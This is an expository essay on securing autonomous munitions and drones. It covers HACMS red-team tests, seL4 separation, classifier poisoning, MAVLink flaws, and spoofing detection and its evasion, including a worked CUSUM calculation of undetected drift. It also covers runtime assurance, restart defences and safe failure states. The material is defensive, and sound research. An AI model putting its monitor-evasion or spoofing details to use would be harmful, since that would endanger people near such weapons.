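In many small drones, an intruder who breaks into one part of the software can reach all of it. Separation divides the software into compartments, and the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to memory and hardware, allows only connections the designer has listed. A camera process has to send images to the targeting software, but it does not need to write to the flight controls, read the keys or signal the fuze. If its only outgoing channel is to the targeting software, an intruder in the camera process gets only that channel. A cautious designer would put the fuze on its own chip and still require certain physical conditions to unlock it.

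An intruder can still do harm through the permitted channel. An intruder who has compromised the camera process cannot set off the warhead directly, but can report a bus as a tank. The targeting software may then select the bus and send the fuze a valid signal.

### HACMS: two aircraft and a red team

The best-documented test of software separation is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme funded in the 2010s by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. For aircraft, the researchers used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly by itself or with pilots aboard.

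Professional hackers, known as a red team, began by attacking the unmodified vehicles. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) say in *The HACMS program* that the team had six weeks and unrestricted access, including to the source code, and found serious flaws in every vehicle. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by developers of the software that later protected the Little Bird helicopter, reports that in 2013 the team also gained enough access to the helicopter that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune.

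The researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, much of it in Ivory, a new programming language that rules out common memory errors. They then proved mathematically that the quadcopter would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message and would eventually act on any valid message that reached it. After 16 months they gave it back to the red team, which again had six weeks and the full source code but could attack only by radio. This time the red team failed to get in. The rewritten software and the message checks contributed more to this early success than separation did, because the quadcopter did not yet have the separate mission computer on which the researchers later isolated the camera.

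The mission computer ran seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel cut down to the few functions that everything else depends on. It has about 10,000 lines of code, few enough for formal verification, which uses a machine-checked proof to cover all possible inputs rather than the sample that testing covers. The proofs establish that seL4's code does what its specification says, and that a component cannot gain more access than the system's policy allows, alter data without permission, or read another component's data without permission.

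Every radio order had to go through a cryptography component, which alone held the keys and could reach the flight computer. The camera software remained unverified, so the researchers ran it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the rest of the system. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the aircraft team's final report, describes an April 2017 demonstration in which attackers started inside the camera's virtual machine. On a version of the quadcopter with a known flaw, they replaced the keys, shut out the operator and landed the aircraft in "hostile territory". On the protected version, the memory outside the virtual machine appeared blank to them. They then overloaded the virtual machine and crashed the camera, but the quadcopter kept flying and obeying its operator, who restarted the camera within seconds.

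### The helicopter

Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the Little Bird, which suggests that a manufacturer can use these methods without being expert in them. They split the mission software into flight and camera parts, rewrote the flight part, and left the camera software and the data recorder largely unchanged, each in its own compartment. They also added a component that authenticated messages from the ground stations and another that limited each station to its role, so a station permitted only to aim the camera could not steer the aircraft.

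DARPA says the red team then tried for six weeks to break in and failed. To simulate a partly successful attack, DARPA next gave the team access to the camera compartment, but the team could not break out of it.

The most famous test, on 9 February 2017, subjected the helicopter to cyber-attack in flight with people aboard. DARPA describes it as the red team trying to hack the helicopter, but Rockwell Collins' report describes two attacks prepared in advance. One used a virus on a maintenance device plugged into the data recorder. The virus could put away the camera and ruin the mission when the helicopter ran its original software, but the new software kept it inside the data recorder's compartment.

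For the other attack, Boeing altered the camera software as if a supplier had tampered with it. The helicopter was set to circle whatever point the camera was looking at, and the altered software reported a false point outside the permitted area. Separation could not stop this, because the flight software was supposed to take that point from the camera. A separate check on the aircraft's position and speed made the helicopter circle before it reached the boundary.

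The flight showed that the new software worked on a real aircraft. The red team's six-week attacks are better evidence of the software's security, because the team could choose its own methods.

### What the proofs assume

HACMS assumed that attackers had no physical access, which is false if an enemy captures the weapon, and that the hardware worked correctly, which is false if a chip has been tampered with. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that the quadcopter's design assumed strong cryptography and did not deal with jamming. The proofs also do not cover timing channels, through which an intruder learns secrets from how long computations take.

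Much of the software had no proof. Rockwell Collins reports that drivers, the programs that operate individual pieces of hardware, caused the worst delays, and a fault in one eventually made the quadcopter's software fail. The Little Bird's innermost control loop still ran on its old code. The complete chain of proofs for seL4 covered one type of ARM processor, but the helicopter's mission computer used an Intel chip, so the helicopter probably flew without the full guarantee.

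A proof also covers only the properties its developers specified. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the quadcopter's autopilot rejected malformed messages but remained vulnerable to harmful messages in the correct format. A compromised operator station, for example, could send a correctly formatted order to fly into a hillside.

The engineers' own claim is fairly modest. Their report says that the approach can produce systems "resilient against most cyber-attacks".

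### HACMS since 2017

On 6 August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker conference, and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's creators, announced that the kernel had "comprehensively" defeated the attackers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* called the software unhackable, even by the professionals at the event. A public challenge is weaker evidence than a test in which attackers have six weeks with the source code, and a state preparing for war could spend years trying to break in.

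DARPA says it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and that nobody has yet hacked the system. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* says that the quadcopter's verified autopilot never came into widespread use. The seL4 kernel has seen more use. In slides from PROVERS, a newer DARPA programme, Collins Aerospace (2025) reports a first integration of seL4 with its RapidEdge software, which manages missions and autonomous behaviours for air vehicles. None of these results concerns an armed weapon that selects its own targets.

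### Why target recognition needs its own defences

None of these measures stops a crafted input, because it doesn't change the software. Even when secure boot has confirmed that the classifier is the manufacturer's and the kernel has isolated it from every other program, the classifier can still label a truck painted to fool it as a tank.

A signature does not protect a classifier against poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data. The classifier learns the wrong thing before anybody signs it, so the signature only confirms that the weapon is running the poisoned version.

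Formal verification is much harder for image classifiers, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a tank looks like in pixels. Researchers can prove a narrower property, that small changes to a given image won't alter its label. Formally, a classifier *f* is robust at an image *x* within a limit ε if *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every change δ that alters no pixel by more than ε. A painted patch changes a few pixels by much more than ε, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. A classifier can also be robust at an image that it labels incorrectly.

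Designers therefore rely on partial defences. They can add crafted images to the training set, which helps most against patterns similar to those they anticipated. They can also combine sensors, since paint that fools a colour camera may leave a vehicle's heat and shape unchanged. Suppose the weapon attacks only when it identifies a tank in both colour and thermal images. An enemy must then fool both cameras to make it attack a bus, but only one to hide a real tank. If an identification from either camera is enough to start an attack, the reverse is true. The stricter rule protects civilians better, although it will cause the weapon to miss some real targets.

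DARPA says that researchers have usually tested such attacks in simulations or under tightly controlled physical conditions, and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The risk to AI on the battlefield therefore "remain[s] largely unknown". The lack of demonstrations offers little reassurance, because DARPA's Nathaniel Bastian, a US Army lieutenant colonel, says there is also no well-developed way to test the systems that armies already use.

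Bastian manages SABER, a DARPA programme meant to fill that gap. It will assemble a red team that combines conventional hacking with attacks on the AI itself. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names two test systems: a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, which is harder and more realistic than fooling one camera. DARPA will also vary how much the attackers know about the system, which should help show how much protection an army gets from keeping its classifier secret.

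AFCEA describes four months of planning followed by nine months with four exercises. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. DARPA and its contractors have published plans and awards, but apparently no test results.

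### Cheap drones and commercial parts

Many small military drones use commercial computers and free software designed for hobbyists and surveyors. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the original quadcopter's maker probably cared more about keeping it controllable at all times than about keeping intruders out. That is a poor priority for a weapon, though it makes sense for a hobby drone, which becomes dangerous if its owner loses contact.

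Protection is often available but switched off. *MAVLink Message Signing*, from the makers of the popular open-source autopilot PX4, says that signing is disabled by default. Even after an operator enables it, the autopilot accepts every message until someone loads a key. It stores that key in a file on a removable memory card, so anyone who recovers the drone can read it. Even with a key loaded, the drone accepts a few kinds of unsigned message, including collision warnings, because some equipment that sends them does not support signing. Signing also does not encrypt messages, so an enemy can still read the orders.

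In March 2026, MAVLink's default of leaving messages unsigned was officially recorded as a vulnerability. According to the entry in GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, anyone with access to an unsigned MAVLink connection can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone's computer. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), the US government's record, classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function. Operators can fix it by turning on signing and loading a key, which costs almost nothing.

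The same is true of the Nvidia Jetson modules that investigators found at Zaporizhzhia. These support secure boot and encrypted storage, but whoever builds the drone has to set up these features. The builder may have little reason to do so, because a one-way drone that flies for an hour without a radio gives a hacker little opportunity, and every extra step slows down production. But if the features aren't set up, an enemy who recovers a drone may be able to read its memory.

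More expensive machines can have the same weaknesses. The US Air Force has used the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by the American company Ghost Robotics, to patrol bases. In October 2025, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, warned in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* that the robot's MAVLink-based communication protocol had neither encryption nor authentication. An attacker could record and replay genuine commands, pose as the operator's tablet and take full control. INCIBE rated this flaw critical, at 9.2 out of 10.

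In July 2026, another advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), found that the robot's app lacked authentication, so an attacker on its internal Wi-Fi network could watch the cameras, move the robot and use its emergency stop. A separate flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. Both advisories said that no fix had been reported, and neither recorded a real attack using the flaws. Neither describes an armed or autonomous version, but on a weapon with the same flaws, an enemy could use the emergency stop and keep the legitimate operator from using it.

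## Detecting a compromise and continuing safely

Hardening sometimes fails, so designers also have to plan for an intruder who is already inside the weapon's systems. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines cyber-resilience as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks and other adverse conditions. Designers of a loitering munition might anticipate an attack by giving it a second way to navigate in case an enemy feeds false data to the first. The munition withstands an attack if it stays under control while part of its software is compromised, and it recovers when that part works properly again. Its owners adapt by changing the design so that the same attack fails next time.

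The NIST guide assumes that a skilled attacker will get in and may stay unnoticed for months or years. In 2019, security researchers working for the US Air Force broke into a data-download station on the F-15 fighter. Handler, Herr and colleagues cite this in *Mission Resilience* as an example of how easily an attacker could get in. Hardening is meant to keep attackers out, while resilience limits what they can do once inside. Reliability differs from both because it means working for a stated time under stated conditions, which rarely include a deliberate enemy.

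Redundancy, or carrying spares, can make a system more resilient, but an attack that works on one controller also works on identical spares. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) describes a better arrangement, BFT++. The main controllers run software that differs internally, so an intrusion makes them crash instead of taking them over. A backup controller receives the same inputs slightly later. When the main controllers crash, the system discards the inputs queued for the backup, including the malicious one, and restores the main controllers from the backup.

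The Pentagon calls cyber resilience in weapons "cyber survivability", which Ross and colleagues consider the same idea. Both concepts put the mission first, and the NIST guide accepts that a system may have to run briefly in an unsafe state to keep working. That could be acceptable for a radar station, but a weapon that keeps operating with compromised targeting software may kill the wrong people. A resilient weapon should therefore be able to keep flying after it has lost the ability to attack.

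### Comparing predicted and measured motion

A munition can detect some false navigation signals by checking them against its own commands. The flight computer records its commands to the motor and control surfaces, and a mathematical model of the aircraft predicts how far they should have moved it. If the satellite receiver reports a different movement, the cause may be a false signal, but it may also be a gust of wind or a flaw in the model.

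One odd reading means little. Engineers therefore often use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up the differences so that a small but persistent one eventually raises an alarm:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + |*r*ₖ| − *b*)

Here *r*ₖ is the difference between the measured and predicted movement at check *k*, *b* is an allowance for ordinary error, and *S* starts at zero. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold τ. Because *S* cannot go below zero, a long period of small differences does not lower it so far that a later attack is hidden.

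Suppose the munition checks once a second, with an allowance of 1 metre and a threshold of 5 metres. An enemy starts sending false signals in the fourth second:

| Second | Difference (m) | Calculation | Sum (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0 + 1.3 − 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0 + 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 + 2.8 − 1 = 3.3 | 3.3 |
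| 6 | 2.2 | 3.3 + 2.2 − 1 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 4.5 + 2.6 − 1 = 6.1 | 6.1 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the fourth second of the attack, although no single reading was anywhere near 5 metres.

### Staying below the threshold

An attacker who knows the allowance can avoid the alarm altogether. If the false signals add exactly 1 metre a second, the sum never rises. The monitor does limit the attacker, though. After *n* checks the sum is at least the total of all the differences minus *n* × *b*, so as long as no alarm has sounded,

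|*r*₁| + |*r*₂| + … + |*r*ₙ| ≤ τ + *nb*

Over a half-hour flight, this comes to 5 + 1,800 × 1 = 1,805 metres, provided the model's predictions are otherwise exact. The monitor would detect a sudden jump of 5 kilometres but miss a gradual shift in the search area of about 1.8 kilometres.

A smaller allowance reduces the drift but causes more false alarms. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, the attacker could add only 365 metres of drift, but readings like the harmless ones in the first three seconds would set off the alarm within nine seconds. The survey *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) lists sudden changes in wind as a cause of false alarms, and attackers who use machine learning to evade detection as a cause of missed attacks.

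When attacks are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) simulates detectors for a robot that finds its position by comparing camera images with stored ones. The best detector catches 95% of attacked images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If an enemy tampers with 10 images out of 1,000, that detector will on average raise 9.5 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones, so only about 16% of its alarms will be genuine. A munition designed to give up at the first alarm would abandon many missions when no attack had occurred. Ignoring isolated alarms is risky too, because small errors from intermittent attacks can accumulate until the robot is lost.

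### Checking one sensor against another

A second, independent position source limits how far a false satellite position can drift undetected better than a more sensitive threshold does. If the munition can also locate itself to within 20 metres by matching camera images to stored terrain, the two positions will disagree once the false one has drifted about that far, however long the flight lasts.

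This works only if the attacker cannot shift both sources together. Drones in a swarm, for example, can measure the distances between them and check these against their satellite positions. But if false signals move every drone sideways by the same amount, the distances still match. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) tests this attack in simulations that run the navigation software of ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. False signals that drifted by 1 centimetre a second produced an error of 3.6 metres after 400 seconds. Half an hour of drift at the same rate would add up to 18 metres, enough to reach a neighbouring house.

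The defence gave some of the drones an independent position reference and used the measured distances to correct the others. This kept the error to about 0.45 metres for drones with a reference and 0.56 metres for those without. The references were the weak point, because a simple detector's success rate fell to 12% when they all drifted in the same direction as the attack. Calibrating the detector on readings from a clean period restored it to 97%, but a crew would have to know that the period was clean.

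### Asking the weapon what it is running

Remote attestation may be able to detect altered software that flies the munition normally and changes only how it picks targets, which motion checks cannot detect. The operator's station sends the weapon a random number. A protected chip in the weapon computes a hash of the software in memory, combines it with the random number, and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. The station checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. Because the random number is new each time, an intruder cannot replay an answer recorded before the tampering. Secure boot stops altered software from starting but gives the operator no evidence of what is running.

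The chip has to measure the memory itself, since compromised software could send the station the correct hash anyway. Attestation covers only the memory that the chip measures, at the time it measures it. It misses an intruder who arrives afterward, and usually misses one who changes data such as the search area but leaves the program alone. Like a signature, it cannot reveal flaws or poisoning in the approved version. It also needs a connection, so if a munition has no radio, the crew can attest it only on the ground.

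### Overriding the complex software in time

A monitor can limit the damage from an attack without detecting the attack. Runtime assurance uses a simple, trusted monitor that overrides a complex controller before the system leaves safe limits, whatever the cause. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

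Simplex has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

The decision module must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. The module switches slightly before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable region, leaving a margin for how far the system could move before the next check.

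Suppose an aircraft never descends faster than 50 metres a second, and its simple controller can slow the descent by 20 metres a second every second. Pulling out of the fastest dive then takes 50² ÷ (2 × 20) = 62.5 metres of height. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the aircraft can drop another 5 metres between checks, so the module should switch to the simple controller as soon as the aircraft is below 67.5 metres and diving at full speed. At 60 metres, the aircraft no longer has enough height to pull out of that dive, even though nothing has gone visibly wrong.

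The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the simple controller stays in charge for a minimum time so that the vehicle can settle. This is sensible after a brief fault, but if an intruder has taken over the complex controller, waiting does not make it safer to hand back control.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

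US Air Force F-16s carry a runtime-assurance system called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that it compares the jet's position and velocity with a digital terrain map. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. In Simplex terms, the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that the simple controller is the fixed roll and pull.

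According to Air Combat Command, the automatic ground collision avoidance system performed 1,670 pull-ups in tests without a failure. If those trials were independent, the true failure rate was probably below about 0.18%. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

But these numbers are about accidents. An enemy who falsified the jet's position would make the system read the wrong part of the map, and it might then pull up for no reason or fail to pull up when it should. The pilot can override the system, as Defence Blog notes, but a munition has nobody aboard to correct a monitor that has gone wrong.

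Terrain is also unusually easy to specify as a hazard. Engineers can write a minimum height, an area boundary or a time limit as an inequality and check it with a few lines of code, as they did with the position check that kept the Little Bird helicopter inside its boundary. Even for movement, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats working out the recoverable region as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. Target recognition has no exact specification to check, so runtime assurance can keep a munition inside its area but cannot confirm that it is targeting the right vehicle.

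### When the attacker goes for the monitor

Sha's design deals with faulty software, which does not deliberately target the monitor as an intruder might. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. The guarantee fails if the simple controller or the decision module does not run correctly. When all three components share one processor, an intruder who controls the operating system can turn the monitor off.

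One solution is to run the monitor where an intruder cannot reach it. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) protects controllers with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that ordinary software cannot read or alter. An intruder who cannot alter the monitor may still deprive it of processor time, and a monitor that runs late is useless in a dive. *Demo* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates a trusted environment that keeps critical tasks running on time during such an attack.

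A cruder option is to restart the computer regularly, whether or not anything seems wrong. *Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that inertia delays physical damage even when an intruder controls all the software. A helicopter takes time to crash, and a warehouse takes longer to overheat. Restarting the computer from a clean copy within that time interrupts the attack before the damage is done.

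*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017), the team's earlier version, describes the procedure. After each restart, the computer loads its software from read-only memory and keeps every outside connection closed. The simple controller steadies the machine while another program calculates how long the machine could stay safe under the worst possible commands. The computer sends that time to a separate timer chip, which accepts one setting per restart and ignores all later messages until the next one. The computer opens its connections and starts the main controller only after the timer is set. When the time runs out, the chip restarts the computer through the processor's reset pin, which an intruder in the software cannot prevent.

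The calculation must also allow for the reboot. If δ is the time until the next restart and *T* is the time the reboot takes, the machine must stay within its safety limits throughout δ + *T*, even if the intruder gives every command. It must also end up somewhere from which the simple controller can bring it back to a recoverable state without breaking those limits. If no value of δ meets these conditions, the connections stay closed while the simple controller moves the machine further from danger.

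### What the restart tests found

Abdi and colleagues tested recovery by restarting on a model helicopter with two fans, mounted on a stand that let it tilt, rise and turn. Its computer rebooted in 0.39 seconds, and the longest safe gap between restarts was 1.23 seconds. In separate tests, an emulated intruder killed the main controller, replaced the sensor readings inside the software, and switched off the fans as soon as the connections opened. The helicopter never hit the surface below, but in the test where the fans were switched off, it made no progress along its path because the computer spent most of its time rebooting or recovering.

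The team also simulated a heated warehouse, where the safe gap reached 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and 44 minutes. The main controller was available 99.9% of the time there, compared with 64.3% for the helicopter. The method suits slow systems better than fast ones such as a diving munition.

The tests gave the intruder full control of the software but assumed that the sensor readings were accurate. Abdi and colleagues say that their guarantee does not hold if an enemy jams GPS. A restart also leaves the original flaw in place, so the same intruder can immediately get back in. The team shuffled the order and timing of software tasks after each restart to make that harder. *FIRED* (2017) takes a similar approach on a quadcopter's flight controller and a car's engine unit, and *YOLO*, a follow-up, resets and rearranges the software every few seconds.

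If the stored software is not truly read-only, an intruder can alter it and survive every restart. Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) therefore add secure boot in *Work-in-Progress*. Checking signatures is likely to lengthen each reboot, however, and so shorten the safe time between restarts.

On a weapon, closing the connections also blocks any abort order. On the helicopter's figures, the connections would be closed a little over a third of the time. A station that keeps repeating the order would normally get it through at the next opening, within a second or so. But a persistent attack lengthens the closed periods, so the weapon would be hardest to reach when the crew most needed to reach it.

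### Recovering in flight

When software detects an intrusion, it usually crashes the program, as Li, Wang and Zhang observe in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Crashing protects a bank's data but may bring down an aircraft, so researchers have looked for ways to keep a vehicle under control after an alarm.

*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) examines an attack much like the one in Texas, in which false satellite signals push a drone downwards. The defence detects a mismatch between the reported altitude and the drone's commands. It then replaces the reading with a "virtual sensor", an altitude predicted from a physical model, and returns the drone to a safe height. Ignoring all the sensors and flying on predictions alone worked better than the existing methods in the comparison. Removing only the falsified sensor worked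 slightly better still, but this depends on identifying the right one.

Recovery depends on starting from a correct position. If the alarm comes four seconds late, the latest stored readings are already false. *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery* (2018) describes a system that keeps recent readings in a sliding window long enough to cover a delayed alarm. After an alarm, the system starts from an older, trusted state and calculates forward to the present. An attacker who causes a slow drift without raising an alarm defeats this method, because the false readings eventually leave the window and count as trusted.

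*Chameleon* (2026) handles intruders in the software instead of false signals. When it detects an attack on one compartment, it replaces that compartment with a machine-learning model trained to imitate it. The models' outputs closely matched the originals, with an average R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. A false alarm therefore reduces precision only slightly, which is an advantage over designs that crash or restart. A missed attack does as much harm as before, because the compromised compartment may keep running. The replacement may also receive the same corrupted inputs the attacker sent to the original.

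*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) reports much better results than existing methods when attacks last a long time or hit several sensors. But the tests used CartPole, a simple simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart, and the paper leaves real air and ground vehicles to future work.

### From research drones to weapons

Small research drones often use the same commercial parts and software as cheap weapons, so a method that detects false signals on the drones has a reasonable chance of working on the weapons. The comparison is weaker for large missiles, which have military receivers, better motion sensors and much higher speeds.

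A quadcopter can hover while its software recovers, but a small fixed-wing munition has to keep moving. At 50 metres a second, it travels 200 metres during the four-second delay in the earlier example. The researchers mostly studied one attack at a time, but real enemies combine methods, for instance by jamming the radio while sending false positions, and they change tactics when a defence works.

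The biggest difference between the drone experiments and armed use is what counts as recovery. In the experiments, returning to the right height or course counts as success, but a munition that gets back on course may resume an attack while the intruder is still in its targeting software. None of the experiments included target selection or a warhead, so they provide evidence about keeping an aircraft under control but almost none about whether letting it attack again is safe.

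## What counts as a safe state for a weapon

A munition that may have been compromised should stop attacking, but it will still be moving and carrying a warhead. It needs to reach what engineers call a safe state, a condition that poses acceptably low danger and that the weapon can hold or end in. Cutting the power usually makes a factory robot safe, but it does much less for a munition carrying explosives through the air at 50 metres a second, over people who want to capture it.

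### Four ways to fail

A fail-safe machine goes into the condition least dangerous to people when a fault occurs. For example, electricity holds a lift's brakes open, so they clamp shut in a power cut. A fail-secure machine goes into the condition least useful to an intruder. The two aims can conflict. An electric door lock that opens in a power cut lets people escape a fire but also lets burglars in, so a fail-secure lock stays shut.

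A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, as an airliner's flight controls must. In a fail-deadly system, the fault helps trigger the attack. Nuclear planners have used this as a deterrent, so that if an enemy destroys the command posts, the loss of contact with them counts as one of the conditions for launching the missiles.

Suppose a loitering munition is circling near a front-line town with its fuze unlocked. It loses contact with its crew, and at the same moment its monitor raises an alarm about its position. The four concepts call for different behaviour:

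| Design | What the munition does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Locks the fuze and glides into the nearest empty field | The enemy recovers it intact |
| Fail-secure | Erases its keys and blows itself up in the air | Fragments fall on whoever is below |
| Fail-operational | Switches to back-up navigation and keeps searching | If the intruder is in the targeting software, it hits a bus |
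| Fail-deadly | Dives at the last target it selected | The target may have been a mistake, and nobody can now correct it |

No design can satisfy all four, so "fail-safe" means little in a specification until the designer says which harm to accept. *Risks and Control Measures* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025), a review of research on autonomous weapons, recommends fail-safe mechanisms and describes ContainerDrone, a framework that switches a drone to a secure mode when it detects a breach of its security rules. Steady flight can be a secure mode for an unarmed drone, but for a munition, somebody also has to decide what happens to the warhead.

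Designers can make a weapon fail-deadly without meaning to. If a munition attacks unless its crew tells it to stop, jamming the radio lets the attack go ahead. Requiring fresh permission to attack means that jamming prevents the attack, which is safer for bystanders but gives the enemy an easy way to disable the weapon.

### When "off" is dangerous

A quadcopter has no wings to glide on, so it drops when its motors stop. From 30 metres up, ignoring air resistance, it hits the ground after about 2.5 seconds at 87 kilometres an hour. Over a crowd, hovering and then moving to clear ground would be safer. But hovering is only a temporary safe state, because the battery runs down.

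A fixed-wing munition keeps moving after its engine stops. One flying level at 50 metres a second, 100 metres up, would land about 225 metres further on if it simply fell. If the fuze is still unlocked, it may explode there. The munition should therefore lock the fuze before it gives up control of its flight.

Shutting down a ship's defensive gun can be dangerous because the threat comes from outside. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 10 kilometres in 33 seconds. If the gun's computer shuts down during the attack and needs half a minute to restart, the crew has almost no defence. But leaving on a system that may be faulty can also kill people. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A reasonable compromise is to keep the gun running but require a person to approve each engagement, provided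 they have another source of information and enough time to use it.

A munition that lands without exploding may be completely inert and still be dangerous. The enemy can study it and reuse its explosive, and a child may pick it up.

### The US Navy's drone boats

Idling is not always a safe state for a drone boat, because a stopped boat can endanger other vessels even though it stays afloat. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by the American company Anduril. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, the boats rejected their inputs and "automatically idled". They became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel were still towing them to shore at 9 the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*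 reports that more than a dozen idled.

"Automatically" suggests that idling was a fail-safe, a built-in response to a fault. Idling did prevent one kind of accident, since an idle boat cannot speed off in the wrong direction. But a boat that rejects its inputs also cannot respond to a command to move out of the way.

In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. They also complained of safety and security violations and said Anduril had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

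According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that several boats had needed a tow because of a software fault, which it said it had fixed before testing resumed. The company said that large exercises combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such problems to surface. It accused its critics of picking out a few failures from thousands of tests a year. The company and the newspaper therefore agree that a software problem stopped the boats, but disagree about how it reflects on Anduril.

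Neither the newspaper's account, the sailors' warning nor the company's reply alleged a cyber-attack. The episode still matters for security because an enemy who learned how to provoke the same response could stop many boats at once without gaining control of them.

Two other accidents that summer show how idling and "off" can fail. Stopping protects a boat only if nearby vessels can detect and avoid it. In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials worked on a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to a Reuters investigation in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the stalled boat adrift as the other approached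 at high speed.

On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor. The plan was to tow the drones with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water, and rescuers pulled him out. In a statement reported by DefenseScoop, the Navy blamed an inadvertent command. If so, the boat stayed "off" only as long as its software didn't receive the wrong command. A physical switch that disconnected the throttle would have been a better safeguard during the tow.

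A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Here too, the explanation did not involve an attack. The Navy and the boats' makers, BlackSea and Saronic, declined to comment. After the accidents, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

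### The forms of shutdown

There are several ways to withdraw a weapon's ability to attack without making it self-destruct. The table lists them roughly in order of how much the owner gives up.

| Form of shutdown | Danger it removes | Danger it leaves | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort the engagement | The attack on the current target | An armed weapon that may select another target | Yes, immediately |
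| Hold fire but keep navigating | Attacks on all targets | A live warhead in the air and a shrinking fuel supply | Yes, while fuel lasts |
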